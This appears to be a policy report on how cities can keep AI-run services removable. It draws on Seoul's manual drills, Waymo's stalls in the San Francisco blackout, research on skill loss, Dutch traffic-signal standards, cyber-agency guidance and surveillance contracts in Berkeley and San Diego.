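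A fallback can also be electronic. Disease control officials took urgent reports by telephone and, within a day, set up forms on commercial websites for most other diseases. For the diseases they later checked, the forms had recorded 3,913 cases, about 95 per cent of the 4,098 in the official system once it was running again. This worked partly because officials cut each report down to a few essential details.

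These methods could replace a procedure but not a lost record. About 191,000 civil servants in 74 agencies lost every work file they had saved on a shared government drive, which had no outside backup because it was too large and slow. Some searched their computers' temporary folders for leftover copies. A city that plans to run its water network by hand would need maps, valve positions and pressure limits stored somewhere that doesn't depend on the failed system.

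### Nineteen thousand officials with pens

For three days in February 2026, about 19,000 Seoul city officials in 720 departments worked as if the city's internal portal and work management system had failed, according to The Korea Times' *After data center fire, Seoul officials go back to basics* (2026). They followed a manual that the city had issued the month after the data center fire. It explains how to number and register documents, get approvals and enter everything into the computers afterwards.

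The city had extended electronic documents to all departments in 1999, so many younger officials had never worked any other way. Eom Seo-hee, who is 30 and works in the information systems division, had never seen handwritten paperwork. But the instructions were clear, she said, and the work took less time than she had expected. She learned the procedure from a document in a few days because officials who remembered working on paper had helped the city write it.

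The drill was easier than a real outage, though. Officials received forms by email, printed them, filled them in by hand, scanned them and emailed them back. The Daejeon fire had taken down national officials' email for a time, and they had to use private messaging apps. A harder drill would leave out the email and the scanner. Staff doing paperwork can also stop to look up the next step, but traffic keeps arriving at a junction when its signals are out.

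### Dark junctions in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went out. Parking control officers directed traffic in shifts from Saturday to Monday, in the dark and the rain, according to *Keeping San Francisco Moving in Challenging Times* (2025), by the city's transport agency, SFMTA. Electricians connected generators to the signals at some of the most confusing junctions and stayed to watch them. Buses replaced underground trains. Human drivers could fall back on California's rule that everyone treats a dead signal as a stop sign.

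The driverless taxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, follow the same rule. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But when the software was uncertain, a car would stop and send a request for a remote employee to confirm that it could go. The outage began around noon and caused the cars little trouble at first. At about 5 p.m. the requests began to arrive faster than staff could answer them, and some cars waited in the junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

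A small shortage of staff can cause a long delay. Suppose 20 employees each need half a minute per request, so they answer 40 a minute. If 50 arrive every minute, the queue grows by 10 a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last will wait seven and a half minutes. These numbers are only an illustration, because Waymo has not published its staffing. A remote team that is large enough for ordinary days falls behind when one cause makes every car ask for help at once, which is also when stopped cars do the most harm on the streets.

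Waymo (2026) told the state regulator that 829 of its cars were in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. After more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Not all of the stops were at dark signals, and some were due to ordinary congestion. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, writes that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have counted stops as cars.

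According to the authority's summary of a March 2026 hearing, people had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases. Stopped cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the outage. At least one emergency worker spent 53 minutes on hold before reaching Waymo, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The high share of cars that recovered on their own is therefore a poor measure of the damage, because one car in the wrong place can hold up an ambulance. At the hearing, Waymo declined to disclose how long its cars had obstructed traffic or how many remote staff it has per car.

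Since the blackout, Waymo has set up an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to tell its cars that a whole area has lost power. These changes deal only with blackouts. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) reports that on 4 July 2026 more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the crowds at the city's fireworks and trapped shuttle buses. The mayor asked the state for stricter rules because he has little power to set any himself. The city's fallback therefore depends partly on a private company whose preparations it can't inspect or order.

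### How quickly do skills fade?

The officers who directed traffic in San Francisco already knew the work. The harder case is a service whose staff have stopped doing the work because a machine does it better. The most discussed recent evidence comes from Polish hospitals. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to AI in colonoscopy*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors who look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. After four centres introduced an AI tool that marks suspicious spots on the screen, the doctors did some examinations with it and some without.

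The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent) before and in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) after. The fall was six percentage points, or about a fifth, with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points. If lost skill caused the fall, the loss happened within three months, in doctors who had each done more than 2,000 examinations.

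Lost skill may not fully explain the drop. The researchers used existing records instead of running an experiment, so the later patients may have differed in ways they could not adjust for. The doctors were also busier, with 1,382 examinations in the second period, counting those with AI, against 795 in the first. Even with AI, they found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the first period. Either the AI made up for only about half of the lost skill, or something else, such as the heavier workload, lowered their rates both with and without it. The study also ended too soon to tell whether the doctors would regain their skill with practice.

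Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator and turned off parts of the automation. Most could still control the aircraft by hand, but many had trouble keeping track of their position without the map display, working out the next step and noticing that an instrument had failed. Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann (2016) tested 126 pilots on a simulated landing approach and found that those with little recent practice were also worse at hand control. The evidence on hand control is therefore mixed, but the 747 study suggests that people in other jobs could lose judgement too. A traffic engineer, for example, might remember how to enter a timing plan but no longer be able to tell which junction is causing the queue.

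The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the same problem in industrial control rooms in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Automation removes the easy daily work that kept operators skilled and leaves them with the rare emergencies, which are the hardest part of the job. She added that the first automated plants relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have that experience. A city could therefore pass every test of manual operation for ten years, then fail after its older staff retire.

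Managers are unlikely to notice this while the system works. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) argues that plausible AI output hides the loss of human ability until something breaks. The paper relies on other people's research, mostly on software development, and has no new measurements. But its argument fits the junction described at the start, where drivers see the same green lights whether or not anyone can still write a timing plan.

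### The enrichment paradox

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, tried to put numbers on this process with a mathematical model. It has two main variables, both between 0 and 1. *H* is how capable people are at a task, and *D* is the share of the task they have handed to AI. A third number, *K*, is how capable the AI is. Human capability changes according to this equation:

d*H*/d*t* = α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − β*HD*

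The first part is learning, which shrinks as people hand over more work, because they practise only on what is left. Learning is also small when *H* is close to 0, because people with some skill learn faster than people with none. The small number ε, set at 0.01, keeps learning from stopping. The second part is forgetting, which speeds up as *D* rises. In a second equation, *D* grows when the AI is better than the people (*K* is larger than *H*) and when others around them are also handing work over.

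These rules can create a feedback loop. A better AI gets more of the work, so people practise less and lose skill. That widens the gap between them and the AI, which is a reason to hand over even more. In the simulations, people's capability stays above 0.80 while *K* is below 0.80, then falls to about 0.59 at a *K* of 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and under 0.05 at 0.95. Park and colleagues place the threshold at about 0.85, though it ranges from 0.82 to 0.92 under different assumptions. They call this a paradox because a better tool can leave its users worse off when it fails.

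They also simulated rules that make people do part of the work without AI, with *K* fixed at 0.90.

| Share of work done without AI | Human capability that remains |
|---|---|
| No rule | 0.159 |
| 10 per cent | 0.218 |
| 20 per cent | 0.305 |
| 30 per cent | 0.418 |
| 40 per cent | 0.528 |

Park and colleagues emphasise that one day a week without AI preserves 92 per cent more capability than no rule, but this means people keep 0.305 of full capability instead of 0.159. The paper's introduction describes this as preserving the majority of capability, although it is less than a third. Only the 40 per cent rule gets past 0.5, the level the paper treats as resilient. If the model were accurate, one day a week would be far too little for a control room.

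Nobody has shown that the model is accurate for a city. It is a simulation, and none of its data come from traffic, water or power control rooms. Park and colleagues set the rate of forgetting from four earlier studies, including the Polish one, by choosing for each the value that reproduces a single measured decline. They acknowledge that a fit of this kind always matches, so it doesn't test the model. For pilots, they treat a 38 per cent failure rate on a test as a 38 per cent loss of skill, which is a large assumption. They also compared the model with school mathematics scores from 15 countries and got a close match, but those scores fell slowly as internet use spread, so they aren't evidence of whether a sudden collapse lies ahead. For that reason, they call the threshold a hypothesis.

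Park and colleagues' estimate of how long relearning takes is probably the part of their work that applies least well to a city. They write that a society which hands over a skill for a decade might need centuries to recover it. The learning rate they fitted to the school scores is 0.013, apparently per year. At that rate, people who start from nothing and never use AI need about 350 years to get halfway to full capability. Trainees in most jobs reach that level in a few years, and Eom learned Seoul's paper procedure in a few days. A city can also hire people from places that still do the work, at least until those places stop doing it too.

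The model's results support writing things down. Raising ε from 0.01 to 0.25 cuts the recovery time from 77.8 units to 28, and Park and colleagues suggest keeping it above roughly 0.10 through training programmes, apprenticeships and documentation. Seoul's manual is one such measure. A city also has more control than the simulated people do, because their reliance on AI grows through many separate choices, while the head of a control room can schedule a shift without AI.

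### When is it safe to forget?

People have given up many skills without regretting it. Hardly anyone could now run a telephone exchange by plugging in cables, and the phone companies that replaced Huawei's equipment never had to go back to working that way. Park and colleagues accept that calculators did little harm. People who stop doing one task can also use the time to get better at another, but in Park and colleagues' model this helps only until AI takes over the second task too.

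Practice also costs money. Suppose a control room has 40 staff who each cost $100,000 a year, and they spend one shift in twenty running the system without AI. That uses up to two full-time posts, or $200,000 a year, if they get nothing else done during those shifts. If a serious failure happens once in twenty years, practice pays for itself only if it saves more than $4 million each time. That seems likely for a city's water supply but not for its parking payments. Seoul's drill cost less because it took three days, a little over 1 per cent of a working year, and the officials still did their normal work, only more slowly.

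Letting staff lose manual skills makes sense for services that can stop for weeks without much harm, such as plate readers, parking charges, visitor advice and congestion statistics. It also makes sense for work that a new employee could learn from a manual in a few days, provided the manual exists and someone has tried it. Many permits, certificates and bookings are like this, and a short drill each year is probably enough. Some can't wait long, as families trying to book a crematorium in South Korea found, but staff can manage with a phone and a notebook for a while.

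Staff need regular practice at running services by hand where a failure causes harm within hours and the work depends on judgement. These services include water pressure, electricity supply, ambulance dispatch and the signals on main emergency routes. Local controllers that take over automatically can cover the first minutes or hours, but somebody still has to decide what to do when the situation changes. The American aviation regulator already encourages airline pilots to fly by hand when the workload is low, for this reason. A city could do the same by switching the AI off in one district at a quiet hour, with the usual staff in charge and the AI ready to take over again. The alternating weeks suggested for Hangzhou's junctions would give engineers the same practice.

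People who favour giving up manual skills often propose a second machine as the backup. South Korea's government had discussed one for 17 years before the fire, so cities have reason to check that theirs exists. It would have kept the Korean services running, because the problem was the building. But a duplicate would not help a city that wants to turn off its AI for making bad decisions, because the copy would make the same ones. That city needs either a different program that it has already tested on its own network or people who can do the work.

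## Which design choices keep AI removable?

People or a simpler program can take over from an AI system only if the equipment allows it. Engineers settle most of this before installation, when they choose the wiring, stored settings and message formats. Suppose a city is choosing between two designs for AI-controlled traffic lights in a district of 40 junctions. Both designs use the same AI and cameras, and both have a safety check in the roadside cabinet that prevents conflicting green lights.

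| | Integrated district | Modular district |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Comes only from the central AI | Comes from the central AI, but each junction also stores a fixed plan |
| If the AI's commands stop | The lights flash amber | The junction returns to its stored plan |
| Power | Lights, camera and modem share one circuit | The camera has its own circuit |
| Messages | The supplier's private format | An open standard that any supplier can use |

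The modular district resembles the "intelligent" traffic signals that Dutch road authorities have been installing for several years. CROW's *Stappenplan iVRI 2.0* (2021), a guide from a Dutch non-profit for roads and transport, explains that these signals separate the program that chooses the timing from the controller that operates the lamps. The two parts can come from different suppliers, and the program can run in the cabinet or on a remote server.

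### Switching the AI off

Suppose the AI starts giving bad timings and the city wants it off the same day. In the integrated district an operator can stop the program, but the controllers have nothing else to run, so all 40 junctions start to flash amber. Drivers can manage at the quiet ones by following the priority signs. If half of the junctions are too busy for that, and each needs two officers for two shifts, the city has to fill 80 officer shifts a day. Meanwhile, an engineer who can write and check two of the missing timing plans a day will need four weeks. Most cities would probably leave the faulty AI running until the plans were ready.

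In the modular district, the operator can stop the program and the junctions keep working. Under the Dutch standard, CROW's *iVRI Interface TLC-FI, IDD TLC-FI* (2022), a traffic-light controller whose program is unavailable switches to another program, a local backup or, if it has neither, a standby state such as flashing amber. In a planned handover, the outgoing program normally has up to three minutes to finish. The controller can then turn every light red before handing over to the next program, which has five seconds to respond.

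Queues would still grow, by an amount that depends on the age of the stored plan. Gemeente Eindhoven's *Nota Verkeerslichten 2024* (2024), the traffic-light policy of a Dutch city with about 180 signals, cites research finding that a signal's performance falls by about 3 per cent a year if nobody adjusts its timing. If that loss compounds, a plan left unchanged for ten years will perform about a quarter worse than when it was new.

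If the council objects only to the cameras, it can't cut their power in the integrated district without also cutting power to the lights, as San Diego found with its streetlights. In the modular district, an electrician can turn off the cameras alone at one breaker. Junctions that detect vehicles through wire loops in the road can keep adjusting to traffic, while those that relied on the cameras return to fixed signal timings.

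### Changing the supplier

A new supplier cannot send commands to the integrated district's controllers because only the old supplier knows the message format. The most expensive option is to replace the controllers. Gemeente Eindhoven budgets an average of €190,000 to replace the signals at one junction. At that rate, 40 junctions would cost €7.6 million. Replacing only the controllers would cost less, but the city would still be discarding working equipment. The city could instead keep the controllers and add a translator that converts one supplier's messages into another's, though it would then have to maintain the translator as well. A European technical specification, *Intelligent transport systems*, covers translators and other ways to leave a single supplier's traffic system.

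In the modular district, two suppliers' programs can connect to the same controller, but only one is active at a time. CROW lists three ways to choose between them: a person at the control panel, a timetable, or a command from the traffic management centre. So the city could give a new supplier one junction on Sunday mornings, compare the queues, and then extend the hours and add junctions. If the new program fails, the old one is still available. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, the United States has a comparable family of standards, NTCIP, for messages between control centres and roadside equipment.

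The standard makes a change of supplier possible, but a new AI still has to learn the district. The city can keep its traffic records, but it can keep the old AI's learned settings only if the contract says so. Dutch signals log detector readings and light changes in a common format, and a new supplier could use a year of those logs to prepare its program before it controls any lights. The city needs its own copy of the logs and a map showing which detector covers which lane. The only good test is to have another firm's engineers try to use an export without calling the old supplier.

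Open standards also have gaps. CROW notes that the link between a junction's program and an outside traffic control system may still use a proprietary format. Standards also change. Hemmes's (2022) *Beheerplan Verkeersregelinstallaties*, the signal maintenance plan for the Dutch town of Alphen aan den Rijn, reports that the town's control centre could not handle the new protocol its latest signals used and needed replacing soon. ITU's *Building digital public infrastructure for cities and communities* describes "soft lock-in" in municipal online services, where even open-source software became hard to replace, partly because of thin documentation, dependence on particular suppliers and a preference for leaving things as they were. A city therefore needs staff who understand the standard and keep using it, because writing it into the tender achieves little by itself.

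### Taking the equipment out

Cameras wear out much faster than the poles that hold them. Gemeente Eindhoven plans to replace cameras and network switches after 7.5 years, controllers, lamps and road detectors after 15, and poles and buried cables after 30. Over the life of one pole, the city will install four cameras and two controllers. If a builder has set the camera into a concrete column, crews will have to break the column open three times just for routine replacements. If the camera has a bolted bracket, a hatch and a plug, a crew with a lift truck can replace it or remove it for good. Accessible housings therefore repay at least part of their cost even if the city never decides to remove the AI.

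When the town of Alphen aan den Rijn replaces a traffic signal, Hemmes writes, it installs a new controller but keeps road detectors that still work, repaints the poles and reuses as many lamp housings as possible.

A separate power circuit is cheap to install while the trench is open, because builders only need to add a cable and a breaker. Adding one later costs much more. A Dutch cost estimate for motorway cameras, *Raming transitiekosten VID*, allows €10,000 per camera, or €15,000 with a surcharge, for connecting it to power and the network, including digging. At one camera per junction, the 40 junctions would cost €400,000 to €600,000, which is 5 to 8 per cent of what Eindhoven would budget to replace their signals. This is only a rough guide, since the estimate is for motorways rather than city streets and a junction already has power nearby. Still, it suggests that a greenfield district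 should separate the circuits from the start.

The separation has to cover communications as well as power. If the camera contains the modem that the traffic lights use, removing the camera cuts the junction off from the control centre. In the modular district, the modem is part of the junction's equipment, and the camera plugs into it like any other device.

### What the cyber agencies recommend

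*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (December 2025) gives advice on adding AI to operational technology, the programmable equipment that monitors or controls physical things such as pumps and switches. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published it with the FBI, the National Security Agency and one agency each from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain. The agencies name the automation of vehicle traffic as one example of operational technology.

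The agencies want every process that uses AI to be able to "revert to traditional automation or manual" control. They advise operators to set performance and safety thresholds in advance and return a process to a non-AI system when the AI drops below them. They also want the emergency procedures that staff already use for other failures to include instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI. The integrated district fails the first requirement because its controllers have no other automation to return to and the city has too few officers to direct traffic at every junction.

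The agencies advise operators to limit the AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decisions. They are most cautious about AI that changes the controls directly, because a problem can grow before anybody notices it. Where AI does this, they suggest having a safety threshold or a different sensor trigger human intervention. They also write that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

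The agencies' advice on failure is that operators should list every AI component and everything that relies on it, log what goes in and out, and record a known good state that they can restore. Logs should also separate the AI's actions from those of people and other machines, so that an engineer undoing a month of the AI's changes can tell them from a colleague's. The agencies also tell operators to ask suppliers whether a product can work without a constant internet connection, and to keep control over when its AI features are on.

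All of this advice is voluntary. The agencies don't set the thresholds, say how often staff should practise returning to manual work, or give figures for the cost. The advice covers power stations and factories as well as city streets. Its most useful suggestion for a city may be to check whether an established technology would do the job before buying AI.

### How much should the AI decide?

The city can give the AI one of three levels of authority over traffic lights. At the lowest level, the AI studies the traffic and proposes a new timing plan, which an engineer checks and loads into the controllers, so switching the AI off changes nothing on the street that day. At the middle level, the AI changes the timing itself, but the controller keeps it within limits such as a minimum green time and a maximum wait. At the highest level, the AI chooses every light change, and only the safety check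 can stop it.

The middle level fits the school side street from the start of this report. If the rule that nobody waits more than 90 seconds is set in the controller, it applies to the current AI, any later AI and the stored plan, whereas a setting inside the AI would be lost when the city changes supplier.

However, CROW tells road authorities that these programs generally perform better with more freedom, and that a flexible program may add little or nothing at a junction with many fixed requirements. Suppose 20,000 vehicles a day pass through each of the 40 junctions. If tighter limits delay every vehicle by one second at each junction, drivers lose about 222 hours a day, or roughly 67,000 hours over 300 days. Even if an hour is worth only €10, that is about €670,000 a year, more than the one-off cost of separate circuits.

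Unlike limits on the AI, a stored signal plan doesn't delay drivers while the AI is working. The city can therefore give every junction a stored plan to fall back on and set limits only for things it would require anyway, such as enough time for people to cross the road.

The controller also needs a rule for when to stop following the AI. The city might return a junction to its stored plan if traffic on any approach waits longer than two minutes twice in ten minutes. If the threshold is too strict, the junction will switch back and forth and traffic may never settle. The Dutch standard reduces this problem by guaranteeing a program three minutes by default once it takes control. If the threshold is too loose, the rule will rarely apply, and nobody will know whether it works.

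An AI that only proposes plans is also easier to secure than one that operates the lights. The agencies prefer designs in which the control network pushes data out to the AI and gives it no permanent way in. An advisory AI can work this way, but one that operates the lights needs a path for its commands, and an attacker may find that path too.

### Leaving the shared platform one department at a time

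The traffic signals may also send data to a city platform that the police, the ambulance service and the water department use. If the departments can only leave the platform together, any one of them can block the others from leaving. The city can avoid this by letting each department keep its original records and enough software to do its basic work, and sending only copies of the records to the platform. A department can then leave by no longer sending copies, and continue its basic work.

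A department is harder to remove when others rely on copies of its data. If the ambulance service uses traffic data to choose its routes, it loses that information when the traffic department leaves. A list of who uses which data lets the city identify these dependencies beforehand. It can then link the two departments directly or ask the ambulance service to test its old way of working first.

Linking every department directly to every other would be far too expensive. Ten departments would need 45 links, while a platform needs only ten, one for each department. This saving is a large part of the reason to have a platform. A reasonable compromise is to add direct links only between pairs of departments where an interruption would put people in danger. A city with three such pairs would need three links on top of the ten.

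A city can test whether its AI is removable by disconnecting one department from the platform for a day. Hefei wanted most of its new systems to use the platform's ready-made tools, so it would find this much harder than a city whose departments had kept working software of their own.

### Testing the off switch

An off switch works only if the city can use it without the supplier's help, the service continues without the AI, and the AI stays off. Under the Dutch standard, a controller that restarts after a power cut waits 15 seconds so that the control program can reconnect and resume control. An engineer who restarts the cabinet to turn off the AI may therefore find it back in control moments later. To keep it off, staff would have to remove the program from the controller's list of permitted programs.

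A fallback can also break without anyone noticing, because nobody uses it. A technician may leave a setting wrong, or builders may add a lane that the stored plan does not include. Suppose, for illustration, that this happens at 4 per cent of junctions each year.

| Time since the last test | Junctions out of 40 whose fallback has failed |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.6 |
| 2 years | 3.1 |
| 3 years | 4.6 |
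| 10 years | 13.4 |

Even with yearly tests, if the city switches off the AI across the whole district just before the next test, there is about an 80 per cent chance that at least one of the 40 junctions will fail. The city should therefore have a crew ready for a few failures whenever it switches off the whole district. After ten years without a test, a third of the junctions would need a crew.

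Cities could add the test to visits that technicians already make. According to Hemmes, Alphen's supplier inspects every controller at least once every two years. Eindhoven schedules inspections every three years. A good test includes a planned handover and a sudden loss of commands, since the AI has time to finish only in the first. Staff should start at a quiet hour and later repeat the test in heavier traffic, because a plan that works at night can fail at 8 a.m.

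Eindhoven calculates that its 180 signals need 4,860 hours of work a year, or 3.6 full-time posts. Testing each junction for two hours a year would add only 360 hours, about 7 per cent. The city also requires that drivers can tell who has priority when the lights are out. Signs and road markings are the last fallback, and they need no electricity or testing.

### A trial removal before expansion

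Cities usually pilot AI to see whether it works before buying more, and they could use the same pilot to test whether they can remove it. Suppose the city tries the AI at four neighbouring junctions, including a busy one. Before the city orders it for the other 36, its own staff switch off the AI, run the stored signal plans for four weeks, take down one camera, export the data and give it to another firm.

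They should record how many hours this took, what else stopped working, how much the queues grew and whether they had to call the supplier. The four weeks would also show how much the AI helps, like the alternating weeks suggested for Hangzhou. The city can set a standard in advance, such as being able to switch off the AI within one hour and remove a camera within one day without affecting the lights. If the pilot fails, the engineers need to correct only four junctions.

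While a supplier still hopes to sell its system for 36 more junctions, it has a strong reason to answer questions and fix problems found in the trial. After the sale, it has less reason to help, because doing so could lose it the city's business.

Eindhoven's city government now buys only controllers that can run the new intelligent programs, but it leaves most of the new functions unused. It will put the programs into general use once they have proven better than the existing ones, a new tool for building them is available, and maintenance, including compulsory updates, is well organised and paid for. This gives the city equipment that will not be out of date in five years, while leaving it with little to remove for now.

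A trial with four junctions won't show what happens when all 40 lose their coordination at once. Staff who switch off the AI after six months also still remember how they worked before, so the city would have to repeat the trial every few years with people who joined after the AI arrived.

### What the extra equipment costs

No published study appears to have measured what a modular city system costs to build and run compared with an integrated one, so the example in which a modular build cost 12 more at the start was only an illustration. The Dutch experience comes closest but gives no figure. In 2021 CROW did not give costs for the new signals because a simple version at one junction and an elaborate one along a whole road could differ in cost by a factor of ten or more. It was still preparing an estimate of lifetime costs. Eindhoven's policy, published three years later, left the signals'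 extra upkeep out of its budget.

Both sources expect upkeep to rise. CROW says the new signals need different investments and more attention once they are running, because they have more components and depend on a chain of data. A city that buys modular equipment should therefore expect to pay for its upkeep every year, and a later council that cuts the maintenance budget may lose the advantage of modularity.

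Skilled staff may be harder to find than money. Alphen has 32 signals and one specialist, which Hemmes calls a risk. If that person leaves, the town could have nobody who knows how to remove the equipment, even if the work itself is easy. A small town might do better to share an engineer with its neighbours than to buy a more flexible controller.

### More parts to attack

Modular systems have more connections, and each can fail or let in an attacker. Hartman and Ramaker, in a presentation for the Dutch signal supplier Vialis, said that the many companies in the chain had made security more important and more difficult, added dependencies and made it less clear who was responsible for maintenance. A supplier that wants to sell the whole system has an interest in saying this, but the agencies also warn that AI adds complexity and new ways to attack a system.

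Blocking the AI's commands does less harm in the modular district, where the junctions return to their stored plans and queues grow, than in the integrated district, where all the junctions start flashing amber. But if staff can turn off the AI at 40 junctions from one screen, so can anyone who steals their password. The damage is limited if that remote switch only returns the junctions to their stored plans. The switch that cuts power to the lights should stay locked in the cabinet.

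A city can use an open standard and still restrict who controls its junctions. CROW requires a program to identify itself and obtain permission before it can control one. Attackers can learn the public message format, so the city depends on those checks and on keeping its passwords and certificates up to date. Few people understand an old private format, which may make it harder to attack but also means few people can check it for weaknesses.

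### When the AI protects people

Making AI easy to remove also makes it easy to remove something useful. Eindhoven provides for cameras or radar that extend the green light for slower pedestrians at crossings near housing for people who need care. If a council that dislikes surveillance turns off every camera circuit in an afternoon, the light may change before an older person has finished crossing.

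Without a sensor to detect slower walkers, a traffic light's stored plan can still protect them if engineers allow enough crossing time. On a crossing 12 metres wide, somebody walking at 1.2 metres a second needs 10 seconds, and somebody walking at 0.8 needs 15, so a safe plan gives everyone 15 seconds every time. If the lights repeat every 90 seconds, the extra 5 seconds take up to 200 seconds of green an hour from other traffic, which delays drivers slightly. Radar is another option, since it can detect a person on the crossing without recording a face.

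Some safety functions never needed AI. For example, a button in the fire station is one way Eindhoven gives fire engines priority. If the city later uses software that recognises fire engines on camera instead, it should leave the button connected.

A list of each device's functions would show the council what it would lose by removing the device. One camera might count cars, help the AI choose signal timing, extend the green for slower walkers and store footage for the police. The council could end the police storage on the first day, add a longer green to the stored signal plan on the second, and then take down the camera.

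## Which laws and contracts keep the decision with the city?

Separate circuits and stored signal plans make it physically possible to take AI out of a street, but the city also needs the legal right to do so. In March 2026 the council of Berkeley, California, had to decide on an agreement that would give it very little of that right. The city's police already used Flock's plate readers and now wanted 16 fixed cameras, drones and video feeds from private owners, all on Flock's platform under one master agreement. The Berkeley Police Accountability Board (2026) listed the terms that worried it in *Police Accountability Board Recommendations to Council*.

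Berkeley could leave the agreement early only if Flock went out of business, or committed a "material breach" and failed to repair it within 30 days. The agreement did not define "material breach". Flock could leave if a scandal in Berkeley threatened Flock's reputation. In Mountain View, the board writes, a statewide search setting had been on at 29 of 30 cameras since they went up, and more than 250 agencies had made about 600,000 unauthorised searches. If Berkeley discovered the same problem, Flock could turn off the setting within 30 days, argue that it had repaired the breach, and hold Berkeley to the rest of the term.

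A company that bought Flock could take over the agreement, including years of plate scans, without the city's consent. Flock would also have a permanent licence to use "anonymized data", meaning city data without identifying details, to develop its products, even after the contract ended. The board doubts that such data stays anonymous, because each scan includes a place and a time. Anyone who knows that a neighbour's car leaves one street at 6.40 every morning and reaches a certain hospital by 7 could probably find its record without the plate number.

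The agreement also capped Flock's liability at a year's fees, roughly $65,000 to $80,000 per programme. San Diego's surveillance law, discussed below, entitles people to at least $1,000 each if the city uses such equipment on them in material violation of its rules. If Berkeley owed its residents the same, 80 successful claims would reach the cap, and the city would have to pay anything above it.

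The board's job is to look for problems, and it had received the agreement less than 27 hours before it met. But it gives the section number for each term, and it acknowledges that Flock leaves ownership of the data with the city and promises not to sell it. It also accepts that using one supplier for everything would bring operational benefits. Its main argument is that the city has the most bargaining power before it signs, and much less once officers have built their routines around the platform.

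### Terms that let a city leave

The board proposed nine amendments, including a right to leave on reasonable notice and a written certificate that Flock had deleted the city's data. These amendments and the failures in other cities suggest seven exit terms.

| Exit term | What the contract should provide | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving without cause | The city can end the contract on short notice without proving fault | Berkeley would have to prove a breach that Flock had failed to repair |
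| Removal by a date | The supplier collects its equipment by a fixed day, after which the city may take it down | Cameras in Surprise, Arizona, were still up more than a month after the contract ended |
| Deletion with proof | The supplier certifies that it has deleted the data, including copies and derived data | San Diego had only Ubicquia's assurances in 2020 |
| Handover help | The contract fixes the date, the test and the price of the handover | Yeongjong's waste network waited almost nine years for a handover agreement |
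| Rights to data and settings | The city keeps its records, logs and settings in a format that other firms can read | A new supplier may have to start from scratch |
| Consent to a new owner | The city can refuse or leave if someone buys the supplier | San Diego got a streetlight supplier it had not chosen |
| Payment disputes | The supplier switches off first and argues about money afterwards | Ubicquia refused to stop storing footage until San Diego paid its bill |

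San Diego's five-year contract with Ubicquia, signed in 2023, includes several of these terms. The city can end the contract without cause on 30 days' written notice, or at any time if the council does not approve the technology. Ubicquia must then remove all units within 90 days, at no extra cost, and delete the city's data from them. The contract also separates the lamp from the camera, which San Diego could not do in 2020. The city owns the new light fitting, and Ubicquia owns the rest.

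A supplier whose customer can leave at any time will want to be paid early. San Diego agreed to pay $1.5 million to have 500 units installed and then $2,012,500 a year. If it left after three annual payments, it would have paid about $7.5 million and would avoid another $4 million. But the city gets no refund for leaving without cause, so if the council votes to leave the day after a yearly payment, the city has already paid for up to a year of service it no longer wants.

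The city can also suspend the service for up to six months on ten days' notice. This is the most useful term for testing rollback, because staff could switch the cameras off, see what the police miss without them, and then decide whether to end the contract.

Other terms give the city less control. If the city wants to tighten its rules on how officers use the cameras, it must give Ubicquia 120 days' notice, and Ubicquia may end the contract if the new rules materially change its obligations. The city can therefore end the contract with less notice than it needs to tighten those rules. It must also supply power to every unit around the clock and may not remove or adjust the hardware. Unplugging the cameras, as police in Plymouth did, would probably breach the contract while it was in force.

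Under the contract, Ubicquia owns the data on how the equipment is running, including the height and type of each pole and the hours each lamp has burned. A rival bidding for the city's lighting would want those records. Ubicquia also has a permanent licence, much like the one that worried Berkeley's board, to include the city's data in aggregated statistics, though the statistics may not identify anyone.

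There is also no money set aside in case Ubicquia fails to collect its equipment. San Diego's standard terms let it demand a bond, a guarantee from a third party, worth 25 per cent of the contract. The city waived the bond, which would have been about $2.9 million. In Toronto, Sidewalk Labs had agreed to provide such security.

Cities can use standard clauses for some of these terms. Amsterdam drew up a set for buying algorithms, and procurement specialists working with the European Commission developed it into a European set, updated in March 2025, with a full version for high-risk AI and a lighter one for other systems. The clauses require suppliers to keep logs, hand over documentation and make human oversight possible. But they leave payment, liability and intellectual property to the main contract, so a city that attached them and changed nothing else could still end up in Berkeley's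 position.

### A vote every year

San Diego's 2023 contract depends on the council's approval because of a law the council passed in 2022. Axios' *How San Diego gets surveillance tech approved* (2026) traces the law to the controversy over the undisclosed use of the first streetlight cameras. The current version is San Diego City Council's *Ordinance Number O-21762* (2024), known as the TRUST Ordinance.

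A department that wants new surveillance equipment first holds a public meeting in every council district where the equipment would operate. The department then writes an impact report and a use policy, which sets binding rules on who may use the equipment and for what. A privacy board has 90 days to advise. The council may approve the equipment only if the benefits outweigh the costs, the proposed use protects civil rights, and no effective alternative would cost less and intrude less.

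The department must report every year it uses the equipment, and the council can then keep, change or withdraw its approval. The law also voids any contract term that conflicts with it, so a supplier can't use a secrecy clause to keep the public from reading a use policy.

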